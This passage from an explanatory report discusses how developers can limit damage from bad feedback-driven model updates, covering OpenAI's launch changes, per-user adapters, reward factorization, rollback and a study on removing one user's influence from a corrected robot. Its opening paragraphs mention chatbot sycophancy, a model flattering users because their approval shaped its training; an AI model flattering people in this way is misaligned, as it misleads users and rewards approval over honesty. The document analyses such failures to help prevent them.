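- It would improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and better measure whether models follow its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants them to behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

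The first change matters most, because it allows other evidence to outweigh users' approval. The alpha phase is less likely to help with sycophancy, since volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else. Their written comments can still reveal more than a thumbs-up, however. OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would stop a launch, so the decision still depends on the judgement of people who may be under pressure to release the model.

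### Giving each user a separate add-on

To limit the damage from a bad update that passes testing, a developer can also leave the shared model unchanged and store what each user teaches in a small add-on. The add-on may be an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or a prefix (a learned code that the software puts in front of each prompt). A mistaken correction then affects only the person who gave it.

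The drawback is that each add-on learns from little data. Suppose people's ideal stopping distances for the care robot typically differ from the average by 5 centimetres, so a robot that uses the average for everybody is typically off by that much. Suppose also that each correction is typically off by 10 centimetres. A robot that learns only from its own user will typically be off by 10/√m centimetres after m corrections, which is 10 after one, 5 after four and 2.5 after sixteen, so it does better than the average only from the fifth correction onwards. A robot that starts from the average and gradually gives more weight to its user does better than either. After four corrections, its typical error is about 3.5 centimetres, compared with 5 for the other two.

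Experiments with language models also suggest that add-ons help most where people differ and the system has plenty of data. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) gave each user an adapter trained on that user's records. On a task that involves tagging films, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 48.8%. An adapter trained on somebody else's records added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain was personal. But the average gain per user was only 3.0 points, which means that the people with the most requests benefited most. On most other tasks the gain was small or absent. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people rated the personalised version only 1.46 points above the one trained on pooled ratings. (That version was not a pure add-on, because its training also changed the shared weights.)

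An add-on that learns from only one user's feedback does not protect that user from their own mistakes. Scattered errors tend to average out, but if the user makes the same mistake every time, no one else's feedback offsets it.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a separate reward model for each user with one trained on everybody's choices. In one dataset, a simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices badly, but the separate model predicted them well. However, learning individual tastes also made reward models worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers. Their scores fell by up to 20% on two synthetic datasets in which users disagreed a lot, but hardly changed on a third, in which real people mostly agreed about summaries. The study didn't test chatbots trained on these reward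 models, but training a chatbot on a reward model with this weakness would discourage unsafe answers less.

A compromise is to let users choose among things that the system has learned from everyone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared ones:

user's reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₖ × rₖ

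The shared rewards r₁ to rₖ come from many people's judgements, and the system only has to learn each new user's weights. Ten responses were enough to learn these, and people preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. This design should also limit the harm from a user's mistakes, because bad feedback can give the shared rewards the wrong weights but cannot create a new reward.

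Keeping users' feedback separate also has a drawback for society, because it can lead models to disagree about politics even when everybody votes sincerely. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from a group that was 90% Democrats and the other from a group that was 90% Republicans. The copies then gave different answers to 31.9% of new survey questions. This figure fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. This comparison used a very small model and one run per condition. In repeated runs with three larger models and separate feedback, the average was between 12% and 41%. The 90–10 split is more extreme than real audiences.

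### Returning to an earlier version

If a bad update gets through, the simplest remedy is to restore the previous version. The software in *The Frontier Must Grow* keeps a permanent record of each release, including its parent version, training data, settings and test results. A single command returns the service to the parent version. LinkedIn's support system likewise keeps long-term knowledge only in versions that it has tested and can withdraw.

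Undoing a saved note can be just as simple. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that personal assistants rewrite users' claims as notes to guide themselves, then apply those notes even to unrelated subjects. Editing the notes reduced failures to what they would have been if the claims had stayed in the original conversation.

Restoring an old version of a trained model also discards everything useful that the system has learned since. Qin and colleagues add that an old robot skill may no longer suit an environment that has changed. If the harm came from one person among many, the operator would prefer to remove only that person's influence.

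### Removing one person from a robot's training

*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies this problem for a robot that several people correct in turn. If one of them later withdraws consent, or turns out to have taught the robot something harmful, deleting that person's corrections may not be enough. Suppose Ann teaches the robot to use the lower of two gaps in a wall. Bob then corrects a robot that already heads for the lower gap, so his corrections partly reflect what Ann taught.

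Pathak and Krishna therefore define the goal as the robot that would exist if the person had never taken part. An operator with real users can never see this robot, because everyone else would have to repeat weeks of corrections. The researchers used scripted users, which are programs with fixed preferences, so they could rerun the whole history with one user left out.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot picks up an object, carries it through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. The users disagree about which gap to use, exactly where to put the object and how fast to move. In the second, an arm with three joints moves an object from a table to a shelf, and the users disagree about which way the elbow should point, where the object should go and how fast the joints may turn. In the main experiments, three users each had four sessions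 of ten attempts. After each session, the robot trained on a mixture of that session's corrections (50%), corrections from earlier sessions (25%) and its original demonstrations (25%).

The users corrected the robot in one of two ways. In a takeover, the user seizes control as soon as the robot does something they dislike, and steers until the attempt ends. In a nudge, the user only shifts the robot's action, and the robot records the mixture:

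a = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

The correction strength α is 1 for a takeover. At α = 0.3, the recorded action is still 70% the robot's own.

Suppose Ann has taught the robot to steer 10 units down, and Bob wants it to steer 10 units up. If he nudges it with α = 0.3, the robot records a correction of 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4. Bob pushed upwards, but the robot now has another example of steering down. Without Ann's training, the robot might have gone straight ahead, and it would have recorded the same nudge as +3. If Bob takes over instead, the robot records +10 in both cases.

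The researchers compared two main ways to remove a user's influence. One-pass retraining starts from the original robot and trains once on everybody else's corrections, mixed together. Replay repeats the other users' sessions in their original order, with the same settings and random numbers. The table shows how close replay came to the goal, with 1 being as close as the randomness of training allows. It also shows how much of the removed user's influence remained, as a share, beyond the amount that this randomness makes unavoidable. For that measure, 0 or below is ideal.

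| Task | Correction | Distance after replay | Influence left by replay | Influence left by one-pass retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Takeover | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| Delivery | Nudge (α = 0.3) | 1.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Arm | Takeover | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Arm | Nudge (α = 0.3) | 1.69 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

After takeovers, replay reached the goal in both tasks, but one-pass retraining did not, mainly because it lost the order of training. To test this, Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original, unchanged robot, so that nobody's corrections could depend on anyone else's. In the delivery task, one-pass retraining still missed the goal by just as much, and replaying the sessions in shuffled order missed it too. The last sessions in training have a particularly strong effect, which is lost when all the sessions are mixed together.

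When users had nudged the robot, no tested method reached the goal. Replay failed at nudge strengths from 0.2 to 0.6, though it removed as much influence as possible when nudges were very weak (0.1) or nearly takeovers (0.8). The researchers also tried to rebuild each correction by adding the user's logged nudge to the robot's action in the replay, but this made the results worse. Even using the users' true preferences, which no operator would know, brought the robot's actions hardly any closer to the goal. The removed user had also changed which situations the other users saw, and the log contained no corrections for situations that never arose.

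### Old data and old habits

An operator might instead ignore the harmful user's future feedback and let the other users correct the robot. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a user who taught the delivery robot to put objects down just outside the goal. That habit faded within eight further rounds of training, because every remaining user corrected it. The robot's habit of using the same user's preferred gap was harder to remove. The table shows how much more often the robot used that gap than did a robot the user had never corrected, when all the remaining users preferred the other gap.

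| Further rounds of training | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old corrections still in use | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Old corrections deleted | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The habit shrank to 15% of its original size and stayed there because each round of training reused the old corrections. After the researchers deleted those corrections, the habit shrank to 2%. A company that withdraws a bad model but keeps the feedback behind it could bring the problem back the next time it trains a model.

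Two other methods sharply reduced the arm's success rate. Training it to fit the removed user's corrections less well lowered the rate from 76% to 54%. Giving each user an adapter and then deleting one lowered it to 2%, because each adapter had been trained with the others active and depended on them. An adapter is therefore easy to remove only if the rest of the system works without it, as when a chatbot loads only the current user's adapter.

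The operator also has to know which user to remove. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replaying the log without each user in turn identified the right one in 85–95% of runs. With six ordinary users, this method could not reliably rank their influence: the correlation with the true ranking was only 0.25 for takeovers and 0.32 for nudges, where 1 would be perfect. Counting each user's relevant corrections did about as well, without the 18,000 training steps that replay needed.

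### What to record in advance

These experiments used small networks and perfectly consistent users, and the removed user's influence was not much larger than the effect of randomness in training. Replay would also take far more computation for a large chatbot with millions of users. But the experiments suggest that an operator needs to record, from the start, the order of the updates, their random seeds and the number of training steps in each, as well as who gave which correction. Saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, are optional if the operator can replay everything from the beginning, but they save work. If the removed user's first session was the third of twelve, the operator can start from the checkpoint just before it.

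If the operator notices a bad update before anyone has reacted to the changed system, restoring the last checkpoint removes it completely. After that, other people's feedback may carry the update's influence. Edits to a chatbot's draft are probably like nudges in this respect, though nobody has tested this. A developer who changes two lines of a twenty-line suggestion leaves eighteen lines of the model's own code in the example it learns from. Recording which version of the model produced each draft would at least let a company find and set aside edits to a bad version's drafts.

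The log also creates a privacy risk, because it contains the corrections of the person who asked to leave, and every checkpoint after that person's first session reflects those corrections. Pathak and Krishna advise operators to delete both once the replay is finished.
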